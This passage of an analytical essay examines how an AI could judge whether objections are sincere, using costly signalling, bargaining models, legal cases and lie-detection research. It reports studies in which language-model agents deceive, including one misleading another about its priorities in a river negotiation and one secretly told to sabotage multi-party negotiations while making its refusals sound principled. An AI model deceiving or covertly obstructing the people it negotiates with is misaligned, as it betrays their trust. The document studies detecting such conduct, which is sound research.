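A second test, which needs no record of earlier choices, is to compare what the speaker gets if the listener believes her with what she gets otherwise. A large gain from being believed is a reason for suspicion. People apply this test to salesmen and to witnesses who stand to inherit.

But sincere objectors also gain when an AI believes them. Suppose the neighbours pay 50 to anyone who withdraws an objection. Objecting then takes a resident with v = +10 from 10 to 60, and one with v = −30 from −30 to 20. Both gain 50, because (v + 50) − v is 50 whatever v is, so the size of the payment doesn't help to distinguish sincere objectors from strategic ones.

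A motive is more informative if only some people have it. Suppose every feigner has a private reason to object, such as owning a rival business that would be hurt unless the AI changed the proposal, and 40% of sincere objectors have such a reason too. Finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which raises a 20% probability of feigning to 38%, so the objection is still more likely to be sincere.

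The absence of a motive is stronger evidence, since a refusal is believable when it can't lead to a better offer. But the AI would have to be sure it hadn't overlooked a motive, such as a grudge or a secret payment from someone who wants the project to fail.

### Lies in Diplomacy

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector that relies partly on this second test. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each controlling a country, compete for 34 supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their moves simultaneously. They often promise each other help, but nothing forces them to keep their word.

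Their method has three steps. First, software converts each message into a logical notation called Abstract Meaning Representation. It then looks for a proposal, which consists of the moves the sender wants from the recipient and the moves the sender promises to make. "Support me into Bulgaria and I'll support you into Kiel" contains both parts.

Second, the method calculates whether the proposal is too good to be true, using Cicero, an AI from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level and can estimate how well each country will do after any combination of moves. Let m be the recipient's own plan and m′ the moves the sender asks for. Let n′ be the moves the sender promises and n the moves it might make instead. Let u be Cicero's estimate of how well a player will do. The figures in the last column are invented.

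| Quantity | Definition | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | u(m′, n′) − u(m, n′) for the recipient | How much the recipient gains by going along, if the sender keeps the promise | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Switch | u(m′, n′) − u(m′, n) for the recipient | How much the recipient loses if the sender breaks it | 14 − 6 = 8 |
| Edge | u(m′, n) − u(m, n) for the sender | How much the sender gains if the recipient falls for it | 15 − 9 = 6 |

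Third, a small neural network takes these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording from the language model BERT, and classifies the message as a lie or not. The researchers trained and tested it on twelve games from a dataset that Peskov and colleagues published in 2020, in which players had marked their own lies. In those games, 842 of the 17,289 messages contained a lie.

The test used 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. Of the 20 messages the method flagged, 19 were lies (a precision of 0.950). It therefore caught 19 of the 80 lies (a recall of 0.238) and missed 61. A flag was strong evidence of lying, but the lack of one was only weak evidence of honesty, since about 6% of the unflagged messages were lies, compared with 8% of all messages.

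With so few flags, the precision is uncertain. Four more false alarms would have cut it to 79%. It was lower, at 72.7%, on a second dataset of games between people and Cicero, where human reviewers checked flagged messages against the moves the sender then made. The researchers also didn't test their classifier without Bait, Switch and Edge, so it isn't clear how much these three quantities contributed beyond the wording.

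For comparison, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to judge the messages directly. It flagged 45.5% of them, including just over half of the lies, but only 9.5% of its flags were correct, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random. It often treated any departure from the moves Cicero predicted as a sign of deceit, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. A larger or newer model might do better.

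A motive to deceive isn't proof of deception. In the classifier's one false alarm, the Diplomacy player controlling Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on England. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking the promise, but kept it. Diplomacy players often have reasons to lie and the game allows it, yet by their own account they lied in only about 5% of messages. Those messages include a lot of small talk, but the figure still suggests that people pass up many chances to deceive.

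### From promises to objections

A false promise in Diplomacy is easier to detect than a feigned objection. Everyone sees at the end of the turn whether a player made the promised move, but no later event reveals what an objector really wants. The players also labelled their own lies, which gave the researchers training data. Residents who had feigned objections would have little reason to admit it to a system that might then refuse to pay them.

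Cicero could calculate Edge because every player wants roughly the same thing, and the map shows how close each one is to getting it. The AI doesn't know how much each outcome is worth to the residents, which is what it is trying to find out. Bait and Switch have no clear counterpart here, because someone who refuses a proposal isn't promising anything.

A bare refusal also resembles the messages that the method handled worst. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the software could extract. The researchers corrected the extraction by hand for the other 20, but recall rose only to 0.300. The method might work better on an objector who makes a specific offer, such as "I'll agree if you move the bins", but it would still test whether she will keep her word rather than whether she minds the bins.

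An example in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) comes closer to a feigned objection. Two language models play countries negotiating over a shared river. Country A cares most about irrigation but gets a better deal by leading Country B to think its main concern is hydropower. Because A phrases this cautiously and never openly contradicts itself, it scores only 0.2 on a measure that counts falsehoods, but it scores 0.72 on a measure of how far B's beliefs about A ended up from the truth. The researchers could calculate the second score because they had assigned A's priorities. An AI dealing with a real objector would have to estimate her priorities, for instance from the flats she had turned down.

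## Does bearing a cost prove that an objection is sincere?

Even if the AI can learn little about a new proposal from a resident's past choices, she can still give something up during the dispute. She might pay a fee to register her objection, spend three evenings at hearings, or turn down money. A costly signal is an act that counts as evidence because it would not be worthwhile for someone who was pretending. Whether a particular sacrifice qualifies depends on what sincere and strategic objectors would each gain by making it.

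### When a cost separates the two

The standard model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer can't see how productive applicants are. Some produce 1 and others produce 2. Education adds nothing to their output, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

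A less productive worker will skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so the education requirement, y*, has to be above 1. A more productive worker will get the education if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* has to be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though the education is useless. If the education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it about who is more productive.

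Spence's workers face different costs for the same reward. Objectors can face the same cost and have different amounts at stake, which works just as well. Suppose (with invented figures) that a rebuild will be noisy, and that the AI soundproofs the flat of anyone whose objection it believes. One resident works nights and would lose L = 100 if the rebuild went ahead without soundproofing. Another wants the rebuild and doesn't mind the noise, but she would like the soundproofing for other reasons, and it is worth B = 40 to her. If the AI believes only people who bear a cost c, the night worker will bear it if c is below L, and the feigner won't if c is above B. The cost separates them when

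B < c < L

At c = 60, the night worker gives up 60 to avoid losing 100, so she comes out 40 ahead. The feigner would give up 60 to gain 40 and end up 20 behind. Only the night worker is willing to give up 60, so doing so proves that she is sincere, provided the AI is right about B and L.

The condition also depends on what the AI does for objectors it believes. If it paid them cash instead of soundproofing their flats, no fee would deter one resident but not the other, since the payment would be worth the same to both. Bearing a cost is better evidence of sincerity if the AI responds to objections it believes by removing the harm.

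Even when the fee sorts the residents perfectly, the night worker pays 60 for something the AI would have given her for nothing if it had known her objection was sincere. A fee of 41 would have sorted the two residents equally well. Spence notes that raising y* doesn't improve the sorting and only uses up resources. He also shows that signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers belong to each group, an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than the productive workers have left after paying for their education. An AI that isn't sure of B faces the same waste, since it has to set c well above its best guess to be safe. It could pass the fee on to the neighbours so that the money isn't wasted, but the night worker would still lose it.

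### Where the test fails

If the proposal is very valuable, B can exceed L. Suppose the neighbours stand to gain thousands, and a feigner hopes to get 300 out of them. The night worker still has 100 at stake and doesn't want money. At any cost below 100 both of them pay, and above 300 neither does. At 200, only the feigner pays. Bearing the cost would then be evidence that the objection is strategic, and an AI that took it as proof of sincerity would reward the bluffer and dismiss the night worker. (If the night worker were willing to take the 300 as well, both would pay and the AI would learn nothing.)

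A fee also deters people whose objections are sincere but mild. Suppose 100 people object, of whom 20 are feigners with B = 40. Of the 80 sincere objectors, 40 would lose 100 and 40 would lose 30. At c = 60, only the 40 with the most to lose will pay, and the AI is right to believe them. But 40 of the 60 who don't pay are sincere too. Not paying raises the probability that an objection is feigned from 20% to only 33%, so an AI that dismissed all 60 would be wrong about two-thirds of them, and those 40 people would lose 1,200 in total. A lower fee wouldn't solve this, because it would have to be above 40 to deter the feigners, and nobody would pay that to avoid losing 30.

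Wealth sometimes matters too. A rich person who fakes an objection only for money is no likelier to pay than a poor one, because anyone who spends 60 to get 40 loses money. But if he wants a better view, or wants to annoy a neighbour, he may be willing to spend 400 on it and will barely notice the 60. A poor resident may not have 60 to spend, even to avoid a harm she would accept only if she were paid 100.

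The AI could instead require objectors to give up time, for example by attending a hearing. Someone who has retired can spare an evening more easily than someone with two jobs, so this mostly changes who finds the test easy. Spence counts time and mental strain among the costs of a signal, and notes that random variation in such costs prevents an employer from telling people apart perfectly.

He adds that the right cost may not be available. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit wouldn't deter the less productive workers and three would be too much for anybody. Everyday disputes often have this problem. Filling in a form might cost an objector 5 and going to court 500, with no option in between unless the AI creates one, perhaps by giving each person a limited number of vetoes.

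### Waiting as a cost

A sincere objector loses nothing when a rebuild is delayed, but someone feigning an objection goes without a rebuild she wants. That loss may still be too small to stop her. If the rebuild is worth 1 a month to her, she loses 6 by refusing for six months. If she hopes to get 50 by holding out, doing so is worthwhile as long as her chance of success is above 12%. Her nine neighbours, who want the rebuild just as much, lose 54 between them over the same six months.

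How much the AI can learn from a long refusal depends on how quickly bluffers give up. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) modelled two people dividing a gain, both of whom lose by waiting. Each may be obstinate, demanding a fixed share and rejecting anything smaller, or a rational bargainer, who can pretend to be obstinate. Once both have made their demands, each waits for the other to concede. Only rational bargainers ever concede, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely she is to be obstinate.

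In a simplified example, suppose 20% of objectors are obstinate and the other 80% are feigners, who can concede at any moment and do so at a rate of 0.5 per round. The share of feigners still refusing after t rounds is then e^(−0.5t), so about 39% of the remaining feigners concede in each round.

| Rounds of refusal | Feigners still refusing | Probability that the objector is obstinate |
|---|---|---|
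| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 61% | 29% |
| 2 | 37% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 14% | 65% |

After four rounds, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135), or about 65%. It is sensitive to how fast feigners give up, and would be 80% if exactly half of the remaining feigners conceded in each round.

This calculation holds the concession rate fixed, but in Abreu and Gul's equilibrium the rate depends on the other side. Let a be the share of the gain that the objector demands, b the share that her neighbours demand, and r the rate at which the neighbours discount the future, which measures their impatience. The objector then concedes at the rate

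r × (1 − a) / (a + b − 1)

At this rate, the neighbours are indifferent between waiting and conceding. If they are patient, a small chance that she will concede is enough to keep them waiting, so her rate of concession is low. Her own impatience doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose both sides demand 60% of the gain, each has a 20% chance of being obstinate, and both discount the future at 0.25 a round. The rate is again 0.5, but it is now the rate at which the neighbours, who don't know the objector's type, expect her to concede. Since obstinate objectors never concede, the remaining bluffers must concede increasingly fast to keep the overall rate constant. After three rounds of refusal, the probability that she is obstinate reaches 90%, and it reaches 100% shortly afterwards. If both sides discount at only 0.05 a round, the rate falls to 0.1. Four rounds of refusal then raise the probability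 from 20% to just 30%, and certainty takes about sixteen. Four rounds of refusal are therefore much stronger evidence of obstinacy when both sides are impatient.

The model has some experimental support. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested it in a laboratory bargaining game that included obstinate types. The results were qualitatively consistent with the theory, as participants imitated the obstinate types. An AI should therefore expect some bluffers to act stubborn for a while, particularly if they know stubborn people exist.

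But an insincere objector can also hold out, from obstinacy. A resident who would gain from the rebuild (v = +10) might feign an objection and then be too proud to back down, even if that meant losing the rebuild. A resident who would be harmed by it (v = −30) has a sincere objection, but might settle on the first day if she would happily accept 35. An AI that judged sincerity by how long a resident held out would believe the first resident and doubt the second.

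### Longer service for conscientious objectors

Several countries with conscription have tested the sincerity of objectors on a large scale by letting men whose conscience forbids military service do civilian work instead, but for longer. Someone with a deep objection to bearing arms should prefer the longer civilian work, while someone who simply finds the army inconvenient should not. In the condition above, c is the extra months, L is the burden that military service would put on the objector's conscience, and B is the convenience of avoiding the army.

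Switzerland relies almost entirely on willingness to bear a burden as proof of sincerity. Since 2009, it has accepted applicants for civilian service who agree to serve one and a half times as long as they would in the military, without examining their consciences. Applications rose sharply after the change. Some of the new applicants may have been sincere men whom the old hearings had put off, and others may simply have preferred civilian service despite its length. The length is only part of the burden, because a man who can sleep at home and choose his work may find the longer service easier.

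The main argument against a longer term is that it penalizes sincere people. If the test works perfectly, it deters every pretender, so the only people who serve the extra months are those the exemption is meant to protect. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered this argument more than once. In *Järvinen v. Finland* (1990), it accepted a civilian term of 16 months where military service lasted 8. Finland had lengthened the term to replace its examination of applicants' convictions. In *Foin v. France* (1999), the civilian term was also twice as long, at 24 months instead of 12, and France argued that the doubling tested whether objectors were sincere. The Committee found discrimination in that case, and held that testing sincerity was not a reasonable and objective ground for the difference.

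A defender of longer civilian service can reply that the alternative is often an official who questions young men about their beliefs and misjudges some of them. A sincere but inarticulate man might well prefer a few more months of work to that. This argument is strongest when the extra time is short, and it fails for anyone whose conscience also forbids civilian service. Some Jehovah's Witnesses have gone to prison rather than do military or civilian service, so they failed the test even though they accepted a greater hardship than it required.

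### Turning down money

Refusing a payment is also a cost, and the AI can impose it without taking anything from the objector. Suppose the AI offers a resident 50 to drop her objection. She refuses if she would lose 100 from the proposal, but accepts if she is feigning the objection in the hope of getting 40.

The result is less clear in practice, because some feigners will hold out for more and some sincere objectors will think 50 is fair. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of objections are feigned, and that 30% of feigners and 70% of sincere objectors refuse the offer. A refusal lowers the probability that an objection is feigned from 20% to about 10%. Acceptance raises it to about 37%, so most people who accept are still sincere.

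An offer can also change people's answers. The social scientist Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee recount in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that economists generally expected the opposite, because they assumed that a payment would add to a donor's existing altruism.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested the claim in Switzerland by asking residents whether they would accept a nuclear-waste site, with and without compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study, gives the results. When the researchers offered money, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in one survey of 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The size of the offer, in some cases $8,700 per person, made no difference.

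These were survey answers, and real votes on the Swiss site at Wellenberg were mixed. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% of voters in the local community, Wolfenschiessen, agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository. But Migenda and Nold's *The Swiss Concept* reports that the surrounding canton rejected the repository in June 1995 by 52% to 48%. The Swiss also don't seem to regard compensation as wrong in itself. A later survey, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, found that 71% approved of rewarding the host region as long as the reward wasn't excessive. But approving of a payment to some region is easier than accepting one to live near the waste.

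The reason acceptance fell matters to an AI that screens objections. One explanation is that money displaced a sense of duty, so people who would have accepted the waste as a service to the country didn't want to take it for payment. Their refusals would then be sincere, because they would rather have no site than a site on those terms. By offering money to reduce opposition, the AI would have created real opposition.

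Schnedler and Vanberg (2014), in *Playing 'Hard to Get'*, offer a strategic explanation for results of this kind. Once a reward is possible, a person who would have helped for nothing has a reason to hide that willingness. They apply this to an experiment in which young children could help an adult by picking up a dropped object. Most young children do this spontaneously, but those the researchers had rewarded for it were later less likely to help without a reward. The rewards may have spoiled the pleasure of helping, or the children may still have wanted to help but held back so that the adult would think they needed a reward.

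In this model, feigning reluctance only works for someone who is hard to replace. A son has a reason to feign reluctance to tidy a room if his father wants him in particular to do it, but he gains little by refusing if his father would be equally happy to pay his sister. Schnedler and Vanberg suggest using this difference to test their explanation, which they consider compatible with others. It probably explains only a small part of the Swiss result, since one resident's survey answer could hardly raise the price. Under a unanimity rule, though, nobody affected is replaceable, so an AI that lets people know it may pay for agreement gives every supporter a reason to feign reluctance.

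### Sacred values and pretended ones

Some people refuse compensation because they consider the thing at stake beyond price. Psychologists call such commitments sacred values, whether or not they are religious. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people who hold sacred values react to better offers.

The survey covered 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

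Each participant then responded to one of three randomly chosen versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required a painful concession. In one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for a peace treaty. The second version added a material benefit, in this case a billion dollars a year from the United States to Israel for a hundred years. The third instead added a symbolic sacrifice by the other side, in this case that the Palestinians would give up any claim to a right of return.

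The material benefit reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, as a negotiator would expect. Among absolutists, it increased anger and support for violent resistance. The symbolic sacrifice had the opposite effect on them. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger among absolutist students, although it didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on the will to fight, still warns that buying off committed adversaries could well backfire.

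An AI might infer that an objector is probably sincere if a larger offer makes her angrier, and that she may have been bargaining if it softens her. The experiment gives limited support to the first inference. It compared the average reactions of groups, so it doesn't show how reliably anyone could classify an individual, and it measured anger and support for violence, not whether people would have accepted the compromises. The second inference would be a serious mistake, because the participants who softened also opposed the compromises. They were sincere objectors whose opposition eased when they were offered more, and an AI that took their flexibility as bluffing would wrongly dismiss them.

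People can also claim to hold a sacred value without giving anything up. Ginges and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, in which people reacted with outrage to the idea of trading such a value for money, yet changed their commitments fairly easily. Some researchers concluded that many of these values are only "pseudosacred", and that people compromise on them when they would lose enough by refusing or gain enough by agreeing. Ginges and colleagues responded by studying people for whom the issues were central to their lives, but the deals were hypothetical too, so nobody in the study actually turned down a billion dollars.

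A resident with a pseudosacred value may not be lying, because she may believe that no sum would change her mind until she sees the sum. A feigner can say that the courtyard is beyond price because this sounds better than asking for 50, and she can back up the claim by refusing the first offer. Suppose the AI offers her 20 and she thinks she could get 50 by waiting. If the 20 stays on the table, she loses almost nothing by refusing it. If the AI will withdraw it for good, she still gains on average by refusing, as long as she has more than a 40% chance of getting the 50. An AI that answers each refusal with a better offer raises that chance.

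Refusing money is therefore convincing evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the offer was final. But if the AI commits to a final offer large enough to tempt people who are faking an objection, it has to pay everyone who accepts, including any supporters who would have been candid but notice that objecting brings in money.

The symbolic concessions suggest a less demanding test. An apology for failing to consult a resident, or an acknowledgement that the old courtyard mattered to her, is worth little to someone who wants 50. If she drops her objection in return for one, the AI has good reason to think she meant it. If she doesn't, the AI has learned much less, since the apology may not have addressed her concern or the steps may still be in her way.

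## Does consistency across situations separate the two?

A resident who turns down money may only be waiting for more. The AI could instead check whether she objects to similar things when objecting brings her nothing. If the noise of delivery vans at night really bothers her, she should also object to a neighbour's late-night workshop, even though nobody would pay her to put up with it. If she objects to noise only when she might be paid, she probably wants the payment.

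Suppose (with invented figures) that the landlord once asked the residents about such a workshop, offering nothing in return and saying he would drop the idea if anyone minded. The resident agreed. If 60% of feigners but only 20% of sincere objectors would have agreed, the likelihood ratio is 3, and her answer raises the probability that she is feigning from 20% to 43%. If she had said no, the ratio would be 40% to 80%, or 0.5, and the probability would fall to 11%.

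The landlord's question is a good test because a refusal would have stopped the workshop and earned her nothing. Most past situations lack one of these features. If the council resurfaced the road at night without asking anyone, her silence doesn't mean she didn't mind, because a complaint would have achieved nothing.

### Who decides what is similar

Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others. The workshop and the vans both make noise at night, but the workshop stops at eleven and belongs to a neighbour who needs the income, while the vans reverse under the resident's window at four in the morning for a delivery company. If she cares about sleeping after midnight, or about who benefits from the noise, she can consistently accept the workshop and refuse the vans. An AI that compared only noise levels would wrongly judge her inconsistent.

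The result of the test therefore depends on who defines the categories. An AI that defines them broadly can find a contradiction in almost anybody's life, while any objector who defines them herself can pass by describing her principle so narrowly that it covers only the proposal.

A category that is too broad mainly weakens the evidence. If half of all sincere objectors would have agreed to the workshop because they see it as a different kind of thing, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and her agreement raises the probability that she is feigning only from 20% to 23%. An AI that overlooked this would still treat her agreement as three times as likely from a feigner as from a sincere objector.

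The number of comparisons also matters. If a sincere objector has a 5% chance of making an exception in any one case, and the cases are independent, she has a 79% chance of making at least one exception in thirty cases. An AI that searches a long record for a single contradiction will usually find one, even when the objector is sincere.

### Thirty medicines

Conway Regional Health System, a hospital in Arkansas, tried a test of this kind in 2021. It required staff to have a COVID-19 vaccine but offered medical and religious exemptions. Many requests cited the use of fetal cell lines in developing and testing the vaccines, according to *Prove it, hospital asks unvaccinated employees claiming religious exemption* in Becker's Hospital Review. Laboratories grow these lines from cells that originally came from abortions. Matt Troup, the hospital's chief executive, said that such requests were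 far out of proportion to what the hospital had seen with the flu vaccine.

The hospital responded with a form that listed 30 medicines with the same link to fetal cells, including Tylenol, Benadryl and Sudafed. Employees had to affirm that their belief was "consistent and true" and that they did not and would not use these or any other medicines with that link. According to the form, as quoted in an Arkansas Online column, signing would "support your claim" of a sincerely held belief. Troup said he wanted to make sure people were sincere and to inform those who hadn't realised how widely drug makers use fetal cells. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he thought the debate was about whether people sincerely held the belief, not whether the belief was valid.

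Those who declined to sign got a provisional exemption, which the hospital said it might not extend indefinitely. By mid-September, about 5% of its 1,830 employees had requested a religious or medical exemption, and several of those requesting a religious exemption had signed.

The idea behind the form is reasonable, since someone who objects to a vaccine because of fetal cells should be able to explain why she still takes headache pills that she knows have the same link. But an employer can hardly check whether she keeps the promise she signs, because it doesn't know what she takes at home. A liar loses nothing by signing, while a scrupulous employee who isn't sure she could give up all 30 medicines may decline. If 80% of people with an invented objection signed and only 50% of sincere objectors did, signing would raise the probability that an objection was invented from 20% to 29%.

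The category was also very broad. Becker's Hospital Review quotes James Lawler, an infectious disease expert and practising Catholic, as saying that research on fetal cell lines has in some way touched almost all medical products. An employee who applied the principle as the hospital framed it would therefore have to give up most of modern medicine. She might instead sincerely believe, rightly or wrongly, that developing a new product with such cells is worse than testing an old one on them, or that accepting an injection under orders is worse than choosing to take a pill.

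Past use proves even less if she first learned about the link from the form. A sincere person who learns of the link might give up the medicines, drop her objection, or explain why she sees a difference.

Someone who cites fetal cells to refuse a vaccine but takes Tylenol may also be using the cells as a pretext, perhaps because she fears the vaccine's side effects. That matters to a hospital that makes exceptions only for religion, but it matters less to an AI under the unanimity rule, since she still doesn't want the vaccine.

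### Thomas drew a line

American constitutional law is much more forgiving of inconsistency. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel. About a year after he started, his employer closed the foundry and moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He looked for another post in the company, but every remaining department made weapons, so he asked to be laid off. When the company refused, he quit and applied for unemployment benefits.

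At his hearing, Thomas said he couldn't in good conscience make tanks but would be willing to work for a company that produced the steel for them. Indiana's highest court thought this was inconsistent. It also noted that he was "struggling" with his beliefs and couldn't explain them precisely, and that another Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work. The court denied him benefits by three votes to two.

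The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that religious beliefs need not be "acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others" to deserve protection. Thomas had drawn a line between making weapons and making steel that might end up in them, and the Court said it was not for judges to call that line unreasonable. In a footnote to the opinion (available on FindLaw), the Court accepted that some steel from his old department may well have gone into tanks, but it didn't count this against him. It didn't count his colleague's opinion against him either, because members of the same faith often disagree.

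The ruling doesn't protect pretence. A court may still ask whether someone acted from an "honest conviction", and the majority allowed that a claim could be too bizarre, or too clearly non-religious in motive, to qualify. In his dissent, Justice Rehnquist pointed out that a state which pays benefits on religious grounds has to ask whether claimants are sincere, or any dissatisfied employee could quit and claim a religious reason. The case also concerns what the law should protect, so it doesn't show that inconsistency is worthless as evidence. Whether a court or an AI is entitled to judge sincerity at all is a separate question.

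An AI could easily make the Indiana court's mistake. The court judged Thomas by its own category, helping to produce armaments, and found that he had broken a rule he never claimed to follow. His own rule was about how directly he took part, and he had kept to it. He had made sheet steel without complaint and left when the job changed.

An AI could follow the same approach by asking an objector where she draws the line and then checking whether she keeps to it. This is fairer than imposing a category on her but easier to cheat, because someone feigning an objection can choose a line that rules out little besides the proposal. The line is better evidence if she drew it before anybody made the proposal, or if it commits her to refusing things she would otherwise like, as Thomas's did when he gave up his job.

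### Hard bargaining and bad faith

Labour law has to make a similar distinction without a set of comparable cases. An employer that doesn't want an agreement with a union can attend every meeting, make offers, and still ensure that the talks fail. Lawyers call this surface bargaining, and the United States, Canada and New Zealand forbid it. But hard bargaining is legal in the United States, so a party with a well-explained position may concede nothing and leave without a deal.

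The two can look identical at any single meeting, so adjudicators examine the whole course of the negotiations. Warning signs include making offers the other side could never accept, refusing to suggest alternatives, going back on settled points, and raising new issues late. American courts don't treat a failure to concede as enough on its own, and look for further evidence, such as what a party said outside the negotiations. Even so, lawyers consider the distinction extremely difficult to draw.

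This approach avoids some of the trouble over similarity because it mainly compares a party's conduct with what that party said earlier in the same negotiation. Suppose a resident says she will agree to the vans if they stop before midnight. The AI changes the schedule, and she then says the vans must be electric. The AI arranges that too, and she asks for a rent cut. Each demand might be reasonable alone, but the sequence suggests she is finding out how much she can get.

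It isn't conclusive. The new schedule might have brought the vans in at her children's bedtime, which she couldn't have complained about before. Or she may never have wanted the vans, for a reason she would rather not give, and each new demand may be an attempt to make the AI give up.

Some of the warning signs also mean something different under a unanimity rule. A surface bargainer pretends to want a deal, which is the opposite of what a resident does when she feigns an objection. Unions and employers have a duty to try to reach agreement, so a flat refusal to suggest alternatives looks like bad faith. The resident has no such duty, and if the rebuild would put steps where she needs a ramp and no alternative would help, the AI should expect her to refuse flatly.

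### An obstructer among five negotiators

Watching somebody in many negotiations should give better evidence than watching them in one. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents built on large language models. Five agents played organisations, such as a company, a ministry and a local community, negotiating over a project. A deal settled five issues with four options each and needed four of the five votes. Each agent had private scores for the options and a private threshold, equal to what it would get without a deal. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail, and it had to make its refusals sound principled.

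The same five agents played 20 different games, each with up to 15 rounds of proposals and votes. Every game had at least one deal that would satisfy all four honest agents. In the main setting, two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, who held out for more than their thresholds, and the other two were more willing to settle. After each game, every agent updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, and it carried only these scores into the next game.

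The researchers compared three ways of scoring trust:

- In the reputation method, the agent counted good and bad conduct, and a formula turned the counts into a score.
- In the rubric method, the agent calculated five measures of obstruction, chose how much weight to give each, and combined them.
- In the free-form method, the agent chose its own criteria.

The reputation method shares much of the reasoning of the law on surface bargaining. An agent counted it against another party if that party raised a new obstacle without explanation after the others had met its objection, or rejected terms it had earlier endorsed. Firmness and repeated refusals didn't count. Each game added one unit of evidence, divided between good and bad in proportion to the counts, and earlier evidence lost a tenth of its weight. The score was then

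trust = (good evidence + 1) / (good evidence + bad evidence + 2)

An agent with no record therefore starts at 0.5. If an observer notes three good acts and one bad one in the first game, trust rises to 1.75 / 3, or about 0.58.

Sarker and colleagues counted a detection whenever an honest agent trusted the obstructer less than it trusted anyone else. Random scores would produce a detection a quarter of the time. In the main setting, the detection rate was between 82.5% and 100% by the fifth game, across all three methods and the two models studied most closely. But averaged over the games, the best method for one model was the worst for the other.

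| Method | Detection by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detection by Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 89.5–95.4% | 89.5–95.4% |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Free-form | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |

(For the reputation method, the range covers both models together.)

When Gemini used the rubric and voted on acceptable proposals from agents it distrusted, only 27% to 30% of those proposals came from the obstructer. Most of the rest came from honest hard bargainers. The rubric probably contributed to this, because it penalised agents for refusing when their refusal made a proposal fail and for refusing when few others did. A person with unusual needs will often do both. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that an honest refusal and sabotage can get the same value on the first measure. But Grok rarely made errors with the same rubric, so how a model applies a rubric also matters.

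Detecting the obstructer didn't automatically produce more deals. When agents received only the trust scores, neither model reached agreement significantly more often than without them. When they also received instructions on how to use the scores, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points, depending on the method and the setting. Gemini's rose by at most 16 points, with no significant increase in the main setting. Instructions without informative scores didn't reliably help either.

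Most failures were near misses, in which one hard bargainer voted alongside the obstructer against an acceptable deal. The hard bargainer had usually identified the obstructer but almost never noticed that this made its own vote decisive. When given instructions, agents more often designed deals to pass without the obstructer's vote. An AI bound by unanimity couldn't do that, because it would also need the agreement of people it distrusts.

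The detection rates are also little evidence of how well the methods would detect holdouts. The obstructer's threshold was higher than the value of any possible deal, so it preferred no deal to every proposal. By the definitions above, it was a sincere objector with a pretext. A holdout wants a deal and refuses in order to improve it, which is much closer to what the hard bargainers did. In the main setting, without trust scores, Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the proposals that met their own thresholds, and Grok's rejected 81%. The study classes those agents as honest, and the methods succeeded to the extent that they scored those agents higher than the obstructer. An AI looking for feigned objections would have to do nearly the reverse, which the experiment didn't test.

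### Sincere people who contradict themselves

One of the rubric's measures was how often an agent's votes contradicted its stated priorities. Sarker and colleagues warn that such a contradiction may come from changed beliefs or ordinary mistakes rather than deception. To judge how much weight a contradiction deserves, an AI would need to know how often people contradict themselves when they have no reason to bargain.

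Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people answer moral questions by asking them the same ones up to ten days running, apart from a weekend. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Six pairs came up in every session, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and their details so that people wouldn't recognise them. In one pair from the larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants split almost evenly between them.

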